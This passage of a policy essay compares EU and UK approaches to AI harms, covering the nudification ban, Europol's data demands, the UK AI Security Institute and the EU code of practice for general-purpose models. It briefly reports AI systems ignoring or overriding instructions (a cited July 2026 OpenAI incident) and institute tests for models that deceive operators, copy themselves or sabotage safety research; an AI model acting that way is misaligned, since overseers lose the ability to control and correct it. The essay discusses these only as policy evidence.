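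Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who helped steer the law through Parliament, called non-consensual images "a systemic harm being industrialised by AI" and noted that most victims were women and girls. Newswav quotes him as saying that the ban had been one of Parliament's key demands. Governments and Parliament had separately decided to seek it, so they had little left to negotiate except the wording. Software that undresses strangers in images has no legitimate use, unlike software that sorts applicants, which banks and employers can explain wanting.

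Visible victims and political agreement can't be the whole explanation, however, because online fraud has both. It has far more victims than nudification, and every minister opposes it. The difference is that legislators can forbid fake nudes without forbidding anything useful. A fraudulent email from a bank may be word for word the same as a real one, and it is a crime because of who sends it and why, so a model that couldn't write the fraudulent email couldn't write the real one either. With sexual images, much of the offence is visible in the picture itself, although the software still has to check whether the person is real and has consented.

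Lucky timing also helped the ban move quickly. The amending law was already under way, and it had to pass before August 2026 because it postponed duties that would otherwise have started then. A new law for this one ban would probably have taken much longer. The speed is therefore poor evidence that officials rank sexual images above every other harm from AI. It partly reflects how easy the practice was to define and whether a suitable bill was already under way.

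### The demand for more data

Europol uses its assessments to call for policy changes. De Bolle called the 2026 edition "a critical call to action" in her foreword and complained of "restrictive data retention policies". Europol wants internet companies to keep more uniform records of their users for investigators, and police to have lawful access to encrypted data. It also says police must adopt AI themselves, while respecting fundamental rights.

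The home affairs commissioners have pursued similar aims. In May 2022 Johansson proposed a regulation that would let authorities order messaging services to search users' messages for child abuse material. In June 2025, under Brunner, the Commission published a plan to give police access to data, including encrypted data.

Digital rights groups such as EDRi have long objected that officials use frightening crimes to justify watching everybody. Europol's position gives cause for suspicion, because the agency gains powers and money if people believe its description of the threat. The title of its 2026 assessment adds to the suspicion by naming AI together with encryption, even though the two call for different remedies. Reading people's messages would not stop someone from generating abuse images on his own computer or using a voice chatbot to call pensioners.

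Officials answer that offenders still have to share what they make. Europol says that more and more groups exchanging abuse material use end-to-end encrypted apps, in which only the sender and recipient can read a message, and that companies have often deleted their records by the time investigators ask for them. This is a real obstacle for a detective who has a picture of a child but no name. Successes against sites like the one in Operation Cumberland do not disprove this, because they include only the offenders whom police found.

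Europol's findings are mixed on whether access to messages would catch the others. It reports that some groups move to another app when they suspect that theirs cooperates with the authorities, so the most careful offenders would leave and everyone else would lose some privacy. But it also says encrypted apps attract people who lack the skill or the will to use the dark web, and those people might well stay and be caught, or give up. The outcome depends on how many offenders belong to each group, which Europol does not estimate.

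The objection is stronger against keeping records on everyone than against a judge-approved request about one suspect. It hardly applies to the ban on nudification, which puts most of the burden on companies. However, the law lists detecting abuse and reporting misuse among the safeguards a provider might adopt, and a company that watches for forbidden requests has to look at permitted ones as well.

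So far the officials have not got the power they most wanted. A 2025 compromise text, in a document from the Council of the EU, removes compulsory searches from Johansson's proposal. It also asks the Commission to examine, within three years of the regulation's entry into force, whether such searches might be legally and technically possible. The European Union's *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) deals with the exception from EU privacy rules that services need to search voluntarily.

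## The United Kingdom: from the Bletchley summit to the AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, quoted the extinction statement on 26 October 2023, six weeks after von der Leyen had read it to the European Parliament to press for a law. Sunak said Britain would not rush to regulate, and he announced an institute to test AI models instead. Since then, British governments have shown their priorities among AI harms mainly through the work they give that institute.

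### Sunak's order of dangers

Sunak (2023) gave *Prime Minister's speech on AI* at the Royal Society a week before hosting the first global summit on AI safety. He began his list of dangers with chemical and biological weapons, followed by terrorism and then crimes such as cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He ended with the "most unlikely but extreme" case, in which humanity loses control of AI completely. After quoting the extinction statement, he added that this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now".

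Sunak's estimate of extinction risk was much the same as that of Vestager, who had called the likelihood quite small and put discrimination first. He called extinction uncertain and unlikely, but he also considered its severity, which Vestager had left out, and concluded that leaders had to act because the consequences would be incredibly serious. Like von der Leyen, he gave no probability to weigh against the £100 million he had already put into an AI safety taskforce.

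Sunak's remark about sleep is consistent with the rest of his speech. Air passengers don't need to lose sleep over crashes, because inspectors check the planes. But those inspectors can ground a plane, and Sunak did not propose any power to hold back an AI model.

His list of dangers did not include discrimination, and he mentioned bias only once, as one of the social harms the institute would examine. He mentioned welfare benefits only as an opportunity, listing "clamping down on benefit fraudsters" among his examples of a more productive public sector. The Dutch tax office was also trying to stop benefit fraud when it included nationality in its risk model.

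Sunak asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. In 2023 this was a fair point about loss of control, since nobody had a reliable test for whether a model would deceive its operators, but it was a poor reason to delay action on biased hiring, which British law had prohibited for decades.

Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported experts' complaint that the government focused too much on speculative catastrophes and too little on the harm AI was already doing. This is only partly right about the speech, because Sunak warned about criminals, who were already using AI for fraud and abuse images. He also warned about terrorists and AI escaping human control, but he left out the harm that banks, employers and government departments can do when they use AI in their ordinary work.

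### What the Bletchley Declaration puts first

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed a declaration with the EU at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, puts everyday harms first. The signatories noted that AI was already used in housing, employment, health and justice, and posed significant risks there. They listed human rights, fairness, human oversight, bias and privacy among the matters needing attention, then turned to manipulated and deceptive content. They called all of these issues "critically important" and urgent to address.

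The Bletchley Declaration only then turns to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. It warns of deliberate misuse and of systems that people fail to control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and of the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It does not use the word "extinction", which presumably made it easier to sign, since a government can fear a catastrophe without believing that AI might kill everyone.

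So far discrimination seems to rank highest. But the signatories used the phrase "especially urgent" only for understanding the frontier risks and how to address them, so they may have been ranking research needs rather than harms. People know much more about biased lending than about AI systems that resist correction, so an extra year of study would probably teach them more about those systems.

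The commitments are less balanced. The agenda at the end of the declaration covers only frontier risk, through shared research, tests, national policies and further summits. On bias, the signatories recognised the need for action and welcomed the efforts of others.

### The institute's original remit

The AI Safety Institute grew out of Sunak's taskforce and opened on the second day of the summit. In the foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, admitted that some of the risks were contentious. She defended studying them by quoting the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked at Bletchley with Alan Turing: "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

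The institute planned to test models in four areas. The last column of the table shows what happened to each area when the government renamed the institute in February 2025.

| Area | What the institute planned to test in 2023 | After February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use capabilities | Whether a model helps people commit cybercrime, acquire weapons or spread disinformation on a large scale | Kept, with a new team for criminal misuse |
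| Societal impacts | Biased outputs, systemic discrimination, privacy, psychological effects, manipulation, harm to democracy | No focus on bias or freedom of speech; some other work continues |
| Safety and security of the system | How easily users or thieves can get round the safeguards | Kept |
| Loss of control | Whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people intervene | Kept |

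Discrimination was therefore a limited part of the institute's work from the start. The institute was to study the most advanced models, along with narrower systems that had a high potential for harm, so a bank's own lending software would probably have fallen outside its work. It was not a regulator and would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one. It also depended on companies to give it access.

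The government also argued that only governments can run tests related to national security, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. A university can check whether a chatbot recommends men for better jobs than women, but it will have more trouble checking whether the chatbot's advice on nerve agents would work, and most people would not want it to try. This is a good reason for a state institute to specialise in testing for weapons risks, even if its staff think discrimination does more harm.

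On its first anniversary, the AI Safety Institute explained its purpose using the examples of cyber-attacks, models that resist human control, and models that persuade and manipulate whole populations.

### From safety to security

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that took office in July 2024, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

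A new criminal misuse team was to work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. One of its first subjects was how to stop abusers from making sexual images of children with AI. Earlier that month the government had announced plans to make it illegal to own AI tools optimised to make such images, so the team's research could support the planned law.

Kyle said in the announcement that the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, its chairman, said it had focused on security from the start. Their remarks are hard to reconcile with a 2023 plan that included systemic discrimination, unless the institute had done little about that part of the plan. If so, people who face discrimination lost less from the renaming than it seemed, because the government was already neglecting its earlier promise.

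Kyle did not lower the priority of loss of control. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he rejected "doomsayers" near the beginning but later said that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic" and that "it must be avoided at all costs". Soon after, he promised that the institute's tests would not be a barrier to market access or a blocker to innovation. That promise conflicts with a literal reading of "at all costs", which would require the government to at least keep the option of blocking something.

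#### Kyle's reasons

Kyle said the change matched what most people would expect of such an institute. He may be right, but he cited no survey, and people's expectations depend a good deal on the institute's name.

He also said that its staff were scientists, who should not be "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". This objection has some force for political speech, because voters disagree about whether a chatbot is fair to both sides of an argument about immigration, and officials who grade the answers will soon be in political trouble. It has much less force for hiring. Parliament has already defined unlawful discrimination, so a scientist doesn't have to decide what the law should be to measure whether a model scores the same CV lower under a different name. The institute's other work also requires value judgements, such as how much help with chemistry is too much.

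His best evidence was that the dangers were growing. Over 18 months, the institute had seen a clear upward trend in the capabilities most relevant to national security. In 2024, models had performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions for the first time, and testers could get round the safeguards of every model they tried. Answering such questions is still some way from making a weapon, which also takes equipment, materials and practice. These results justify more work on security, but they don't measure whether bias had become less of a problem.

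Kyle's last reason was that others were dealing with bias. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) named two efforts in his department: the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports developing remedies for bias, and work on AI assurance, which means checking that systems are trustworthy. Both may be useful to a company that wants to behave well, but neither provides an inspector.

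#### The critics

A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* praised fast action on criminal misuse but was "deeply concerned" that the government had cut bias from the institute's scope. He said this could leave unaddressed a range of harms that the government had promised to tackle through the institute.

AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* objected instead to the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The American research group took the partnership as a sign that the government was moving towards using frontier AI in defence and national security. Such models have weaknesses that hackers can exploit, so using them there could create the kind of danger the UK institute was supposed to prevent. That is a real risk of military AI, but Kyle had described the partnership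 as a way to assess what the models can do, and testing a model doesn't commit anyone to using it.

### Testing the model or inspecting the employer

If nobody tests general-purpose models for bias, discrimination can go undetected. Suppose 500 employers use the same model to shortlist job applicants, and it shortlists 20% of applicants with English-sounding names but 16% of equally good applicants with foreign-sounding names.

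An inspector visits one employer, which had 50 applicants from each of two groups. It shortlisted ten from the first group and eight from the second. A gap of two could easily be chance, so the inspector closes the file. He would probably do the same at the other 499 firms.

Now suppose a tester with access to the model gives it 10,000 CVs twice, changing only the names. The model shortlists about 2,000 the first time and 1,600 the second, a gap far too large to be chance. Across the 500 employers, the bias keeps about 1,000 people off a shortlist (4% of the 25,000 applicants with foreign-sounding names), though no one could detect it from a single employer's records.

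The institute has the staff and access to run this kind of test before a model is released. A regulator who investigates one employer at a time can gather the same evidence only by collecting records from many employers. Testing the model isn't enough on its own, because an employer can add instructions or data that make a fair model unfair. Without testing, though, a bias that is small at each firm but large across the country can go unnoticed for years.

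### Who deals with discrimination

At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, and none is dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. The two that matter most for discrimination are the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which enforces equality law. The ICO can demand information from an organisation, order it to stop using personal data unlawfully, and fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. The EHRC can investigate an organisation, require it to draw up a plan to put things right, and support people who go to court, but it cannot impose fines.

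These are respectable powers and, unlike the institute's arrangements with AI companies, they are binding. British law is therefore stricter about discrimination than about loss of control, but the government has assigned its specialist testing team to loss of control rather than discrimination.

However, the regulators' powers mostly start too late. They can act against an employer that uses a biased system, but they cannot test the system before release or stop the developer from selling it. They are also short of money and expertise. On 4 February 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned William Malcolm of the ICO, Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC, and Andrew Breeze of the communications regulator Ofcom (transcript in *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2026). Computer Weekly's account of the session focuses on the need for more funding and closer cooperation,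 and on the regulators' warning that legal powers alone would not be enough.

The ICO told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy and data protection were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. The ICO may well be right about its own field, since data protection law gives it considerable powers when a company misuses personal data. But that law was not written to hold the developer of a general-purpose model responsible for how hundreds of employers use the model.

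### The institute and the ministers in 2026

All but one of the AI Security Institute's publications in the spring of 2026 fit the priorities Kyle had set, but some research on social harm has survived the renaming. The institute tested the hacking skills of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step cyber-attacks from start to finish. It also tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research, which is a loss-of-control question. The exception was a paper on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, which found that the wording of a user's message affects how much the model flatters them. In May the institute announced a partnership with Microsoft that covers "societal resilience" as well as dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

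The government made its clearest funding commitment in 2023, when it promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding as an annual amount for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money. Kyle said in 2025 that Britain had the largest government team in the world working on AI capabilities and risks. The European Commission plans to work with the UK on evaluating models. The 2023 promise covered about six years, whereas in 2026 the regulators who deal with discrimination told MPs that they lacked resources. This contrast is good evidence of the government's priorities, though the regulators have many duties besides AI, so their budgets are not directly comparable with the institute's.

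The institute has also moved closer to the centre of government and is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Kanishka Narayan, previously a junior minister for "AI Opportunities", became minister for artificial intelligence and began attending Cabinet when a new prime minister took office in the summer of 2026.

In September, after the heads of several AI companies called for slower development, the communities secretary Angela Rayner said she was pleased that they were "talking about the threats as well as the opportunities" (LBC's *UK 'ill-euipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI, committee warns*). Her remark could refer to any of the threats in Sunak's speech or to others he didn't mention.

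### The missing bill

Labour's election manifesto had promised to ensure the safe development and use of the most advanced AI models. In October 2025 Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, told the Joint Committee that the consultation on the promised bill had reportedly been delayed until 2026. According to the parliamentary transcript, the government had described the bill as covering "tomorrow's models, not today's". Birtwistle expected the bill to be too narrow to deal with recent systems such as ChatGPT.

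On that description, the bill would have followed the institute's priorities and left discrimination to existing law, but it has not appeared. When Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, secured a debate on 4 June 2026, he asked ministers what they made of the case for a law covering all sectors (Hansard (2026)). In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) stated that the UK had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI.

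Members of that Commons committee admire the institute but worry about how much depends on companies' goodwill. They wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before its release or disclosure of incidents, and does not settle what happens when the institute thinks a model is dangerous and the company disagrees. They want statutory access to models, compulsory incident reports and a power to stop a release.

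Sunak's case for learning before legislating therefore looks weaker now. By late 2026 the institute had spent three years learning, and had found, for example, that it could get round the safeguards of every model it tested. The government could have used that knowledge to write a law. Ministers can fairly reply that the models keep changing, but they will still be changing in 2029.

### The Joint Committee's proposal

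On 14 September 2026, after ten sessions of oral evidence and more than 70 written submissions, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for one law to cover the whole range of AI harms. The committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concentrates on equality, privacy and the right to a remedy. Its examples include software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, software that flags workers for disciplinary action without good reason, sexual deepfakes, and facial recognition in public places.

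The proposed law resembles the EU's AI Act, with strict duties for high-risk systems, lighter ones for the rest and a list of bans. It would be tougher in at least one respect, because the committee wants systems with a high risk of violating human rights to need approval in advance, whereas most providers of high-risk systems check their own compliance under the AI Act. A single independent regulator would set codes of practice and punish violations, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). Developers would share responsibility with the organisations that use their systems, so in the example of the 500 employers, the regulator could deal directly with the company that made the model.

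The committee also said that oversight is not meaningful just because a human is involved. An official who approves 200 of a system's recommendations an hour has 18 seconds for each, and will rarely overrule any.

According to Mondaq, the prohibitions the human rights committee recommends would extend to the development of very powerful AI such as superintelligence, with the details left to a public consultation. The committee might have been expected to side with Vestager and treat extinction as a distraction, but it did not. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* adds that the committee cited the OpenAI incident of July 2026 as evidence that AI systems can ignore or override instructions. For the committee, discrimination and loss of control share a cause, since both leave people dependent on a system that nobody outside the company has had the power to examine.

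That is a good reason to give one regulator the power to examine models, but the regulator would still have to decide what to examine first. Checking for bias and testing for loss of control require different skills, and a single body would have to divide its budget between them. The committee says regulation should be proportionate and target the greatest risks, which leaves the ranking to whoever runs the new body. The advantage is that the decision would be visible. At present, the institute studies one set of harms, the ICO and the EHRC handle another, and no official has to explain the balance between the two.

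The government had two months to respond. The deadline passed with no commitments, according to *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, a page by Privacy International, a campaign group that had given evidence to the committee.

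## The code of practice for general-purpose models: which harms companies must assess

In Britain, ministers choose which dangers the AI Security Institute studies, and AI companies cooperate voluntarily. The EU legally requires companies that offer the most capable models to assess their risks, and nine outside experts had to specify which risks in the code of practice for general-purpose models. Their first draft, from November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination. The final text, which the Commission published in July 2025, no longer listed it but still included loss of control.

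### How the most capable models got their own rules

The Commission's 2021 draft regulated uses of AI, so it left out models not built for a particular use. The success of ChatGPT in late 2022 made this omission hard to defend. In June 2023, Parliament's position proposed duties for "foundation models", the large models on which companies build chatbots and other products. That November, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules on such models and wanted their developers to follow codes of conduct instead. France and Germany had a commercial interest, since Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg hoped to compete with OpenAI.

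The negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023 that gave all providers of general-purpose models light duties and providers of the most capable models heavier ones. They left the details to a code of practice. The three governments therefore got a code, but one backed by a binding law.

The heavier duties apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Because capability is hard to measure, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. The threshold for the lighter duties is 10^23, a hundredth as much, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. The Commission can also designate a model below the upper threshold as subject to the heavier duties, for instance because very many businesses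 use it.

The threshold is based on how much computing was used to train a model, not on how much harm the model does. The Dutch tax office's risk model would have fallen far below it.

Article 55 gives providers of models above the threshold four duties. They must test their models, including by attacking them as a hostile user would. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the models and the machines they run on against hackers.

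The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because the models reach so many people or because of harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning from the model into the many products that companies build on it.

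Discrimination easily fits most of this definition, since it violates a fundamental right and a biased model can pass its bias on to hundreds of products. The word "specific" makes its inclusion uncertain, because old and simple software discriminates too. The definition probably excludes discrimination if "specific" means that a risk must come from abilities only the best models have, but includes it if the word merely identifies the models the law is about.

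The explanatory text in the European Commission's *Recital 110* supports the second reading. Among the risks that international bodies have identified, it lists problems of control, the spread of weapons, cyber-attacks and models that copy themselves, followed by "the ways in which models can give rise to harmful bias and discrimination". It also states that systemic risk increases with a model's capabilities and reach, and depends partly on the model's fairness. But recitals help judges interpret a law and cannot override its articles, so Recital 110 is better evidence of the legislators' intent than of what the law requires.

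### Four versions of the list

The AI Office chose thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs to write the code, nine of them for the part on systemic risk. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, Yoshua Bengio the one on technical safeguards, and the former MEP Marietje Schaake the one on governance. Hundreds of people from companies, universities and campaign groups commented during the drafting.

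The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed six risks that every signatory would treat as systemic: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, the use of models to automate AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. The draft's chairs asked readers what to do about AI-made sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented.

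Five weeks later, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) merged automated research into "loss of human oversight", which left five risks. It kept discrimination and described it in more detail, including models that make high-stakes decisions about large numbers of people and models that pass illegal patterns on to the systems others build on them. The first is close to Vestager's mortgage example, except that one general-purpose model might serve many banks.

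In March, the chairs moved bias, discrimination and privacy to an optional list, according to *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a brief by the digital rights group CDT. Other critics quoted the list's heading, which described these as risks "for potential consideration". The dates in the table are from Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), except the final version's, which is from Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

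| Version | Discrimination | Child abuse images and fake nudes | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, 14 November 2024 | Main list | Open question | Main list |
| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | Main list | Additional risks that companies must consider | Main list, as "loss of human oversight" |
| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Optional list | Optional list | Main list |
| Final code, 10 July 2025 | Example that companies must draw on when they list possible risks | Same as for discrimination | Main list |

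The final text is Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*. Every signatory with a model above the threshold must assess four risks:

1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for example if a model makes it much easier for terrorists to acquire one.
2. Loss of control, for example if a model seeks power or starts to improve itself.
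3. Cyber offence, meaning large-scale and sophisticated attacks, such as on a power grid.
4. Harmful manipulation, in which someone uses a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of important decision-makers.

The list includes weapons and loss of control, the routes to extinction that people most often describe, but not extinction itself. For companies with the most capable models, the code therefore reverses the ranking that Vestager defended in 2023. She left the Commission between the code's first and second drafts, and Henna Virkkunen took over digital policy.

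### Why the chairs moved discrimination

The chairs explained the third draft on their own website. The fullest account of their reasons here comes from a letter by opponents, *Civil society's urgent warning* (5Rights Foundation, Ada Lovelace Institute, Avaaz Foundation and others, 2025), so the reasons may be stronger than they appear here.

The chairs' legal reason was that systemic risks must result from high-impact capabilities. The definition's wording supports this, and the chairs had no authority to change the definition. But they already knew the wording when they wrote the second draft, where they put "specific to high-impact capabilities" first among the considerations they had used to choose the risks, and they still chose discrimination as one of them. They had also considered whether the company that makes a model can meaningfully assess the risk, and whether anyone had shown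 that testing for it was possible.

Discrimination itself can't have changed much between December and March, so the code's treatment of it presumably changed because someone read the law differently. The AI Office had noted in the second draft that systemic risk must mean the same for every company, including those that do not sign the code, and that the lists might belong in its own guidelines. Officials apparently had doubts about letting the experts define the term.

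The narrow reading is also hard to apply consistently. Weak models can write propaganda and find simple software bugs, but the chairs kept manipulation and cyber offence because strong models do these things much better. A similar argument works for discrimination. Few employers would have let a chatbot of 2020 choose between applicants. If a model can assess a CV as well as a recruiter, thousands of employers will use it to screen applicants, and its bias will affect far more people than a weak model's could. The chairs could answer that this risk comes from the model's popularity, and that each decision may be fairer than before. I doubt that the question can be settled from the definition alone, which is a good reason for judges or legislators to settle it.

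The chairs also argued that bias shows up more clearly in finished products than in models, so the companies that build the products are better placed to deal with it. They wanted to make compliance easy by following the safety frameworks many AI companies already had. *Civil society's urgent warning* replies that all but one of those frameworks neglect human rights and child abuse material, and that Meta's and Google's leave out bias. If the EU follows existing company practice, it also adopts the companies' view of which harms matter.

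A better reason for the change is that the code's duties suit disasters better than discrimination. A signatory has to define levels of risk, decide which level is unacceptable, and protect the model from theft. These duties make sense for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because a thief could use it to kill people. They fit discrimination less well, because theft does not make a model more biased and no level of illegal discrimination is acceptable. This supports a simpler duty for discrimination, such as a compulsory bias test with published results, but it does not justify making the assessment optional.

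The critics suspected that the chairs were under "huge pressure" to weaken the code so that more companies would sign. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also dropped the performance indicators that the AI Office could have used to measure compliance. That is consistent with the critics' suspicion, but also with an ordinary effort to shorten a long document.

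### The negotiators and the campaigners

In late March 2025 some of the AI Act's negotiators wrote to Virkkunen to complain that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", as Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reported. The negotiators who wrote included Brando Benifei, who had steered the bill through Parliament; Carme Artigas, who had represented the governments; and conservative, liberal and Green members.

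The negotiators' main argument was that the chairs had mixed up two tests. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* uses capability to decide which models it covers. Once it covers a model, they argued, the provider must assess every kind of systemic risk, including risks to fundamental rights. This reading also fits Article 1, which names the protection of fundamental rights among the law's purposes. But the word "specific" appears in the definition of systemic risk as well as in the rules on which models the Act covers, which weakens their argument. If the negotiators meant what they later said, they drafted the definition badly. A court would look mainly at the text they adopted and give little weight to their letter, which they wrote more than a year after the deal.

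The campaigners' best objection was that an optional list lets a company choose which problems to look for, so a company that suspects its model is biased has a reason to leave bias out. Outside assessors would then examine only the risks the company had picked, and firms building on the model would learn nothing about the rest.

Gaia Marcus, the director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, compared general-purpose models to car engines, saying that regulators set safety standards for the engine rather than certifying every car that contains it. But European regulators also approve types of car, so her comparison supports testing both the model and the hiring software built on it.

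While others wanted a longer list, the developers' platform Hugging Face objected in its comment *EU AI Act* (2025) that the third draft kept "two of the most problematic categories of systemic risk" and worried about the effect on smaller developers.

### One hiring tool, from the model to the applicant

An example is the easiest way to judge whether other rules cover discrimination. Suppose a firm in Lyon sells software that scores job applicants out of 100. The firm hasn't trained its own model, so it sends each CV to a large American one, which tends to deduct eight points for a two-year career gap. Claire, who spent two years at home with her son, applies to a furniture company in Lille, which uses the software, and misses the shortlist by three points.

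The American developer used more than 10^25 operations to train its model, so Article 55 applies to it. It has signed the code and lists discrimination as a possible risk. But because much weaker models also give lower scores to people with career gaps, it concludes that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities and assesses it no further. It must still give the firm in Lyon documentation about what the model can and cannot do, and be able to tell the AI Office, where applicable, how it looked for bias in its training data. Neither duty would require it to discover the eight points.

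The firm in Lyon has the main responsibility, because hiring software is a high-risk system. If it tests properly, it will find the problem. It can delete the dates from the CVs, instruct the model to ignore gaps, or switch to another model. It cannot retrain the American model or look through its training data. The Act allows for this by applying the data-quality duties only to the test data when a firm trains no model. When the developer releases a new version in the spring, the firm has to repeat its tests and fixes. So do all the other firms whose hiring software uses the same model, and the careless ones will miss the problem.

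The furniture company has to follow the system's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight and tell Claire that it is using the system. As a private employer, it normally does not have to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, though a public authority would.

Claire can ask the company to explain the software's role in the decision. If the company mentions the gap, she may have a case under equality law, which has long prohibited unjustified rules that put women at a disadvantage. She can bring that case without the AI Act. She needs the Act for a way to learn about the gap, and the duties meant to provide one don't start until December 2027.

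Other rules therefore cover discrimination by making somebody legally responsible at every stage after the model. But the developer, who could correct the fault once for everyone, has the weakest duty to look for it. The gap between the two sets of duties has also grown. When the chairs moved discrimination to the optional list, the high-risk duties were due in August 2026, a year after those for general-purpose models. Legislators later postponed the high-risk duties, so the chairs can hardly be blamed for the delay.

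The rules work less well when a company uses a general-purpose chatbot for hiring instead of buying hiring software. If a manager at the furniture company pastes the CVs into a chatbot and asks for the best ten, the company may itself become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties of the firm in Lyon. Few managers will know this, and fewer will run a bias test, so if the American developer hasn't tested the model, probably nobody has.

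### What the final code requires for fundamental rights

The protests of March 2025 had some effect. Companies could previously choose whether to consider discrimination, but the final code requires signatories to compile a list of risks that could be systemic, drawing on examples that include non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, child sexual abuse material and fake nudes. They must also take account of incidents and of information from the AI Office and its Scientific Panel.

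The company then decides which of these risks are systemic. To qualify, a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread through the value chain. Samwald and colleagues add features that contribute to a risk being systemic, such as materialising quickly, being hard to reverse, or letting a few people do disproportionate damage. A pathogen has all three, whereas biased hiring has hardly any of them, although it does grow with the model's reach, which is another feature on the list.

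The company must always assess the four compulsory risks. It must work out how each harm could happen, test the model, estimate the risk and decide before release whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. For discrimination, the company has to do this only if it concludes that its own model poses a systemic risk of it, and a company that would rather avoid the work can use the "specific" argument.

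The code keeps some traces of the old list. Signatories should treat a model's tendency towards "discriminatory bias" as a possible source of risk. Harmful manipulation includes exploiting people on the basis of protected characteristics, so a company would have to consider the risk of a model targeting elderly Muslims with tailored lies. But it could still leave out the risk of a model rejecting Muslims' job applications because of their religion.

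### Who signed, and what the AI Office does with the code

By 30 July 2025 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic had committed to signing and Meta had refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. Meta complained of legal uncertainty and measures that went beyond the Act. Article 55 still applies to Meta. Companies that do not sign the code must show in some other way that they comply, and Wilson Sonsini warned that regulators may look at them more closely.

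xAI, which makes Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the risk lists. It therefore agreed to consider fake nudes, one of the listed examples, when looking for systemic risks. This did not protect women from Grok's fake nudes, which caused a scandal about five months later. xAI may have considered the risk and decided that it was not systemic, or it may have misjudged its safeguards.

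The AI Office could not have fined xAI under the AI Act at that point, because its enforcement powers began only in August 2026. For models on the market before August 2025, those powers begin in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The later date will probably matter little for the most capable models, because companies replace them often.

Companies that sign the code must give the AI Office their unredacted safety framework within five business days of confirming it, and must report on each model they release. The office can then compare what a company promised with what it did, and follow up with formal requests for information. Signing the code is not conclusive evidence that a company has met its legal duties, so in principle the office could ask a signatory why it had left out discrimination and tell it that this was wrong.

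## The delay of the high-risk rules: competitiveness and the order of enforcement

Protection against AI discrimination in the EU depends mainly on the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, because the code of practice lets developers of general-purpose models decide whether to assess discrimination. The duties on hiring, credit and benefits software were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed them by 16 months. By then, European leaders had been promising companies lighter rules for almost a year and a half.

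### The Paris summit

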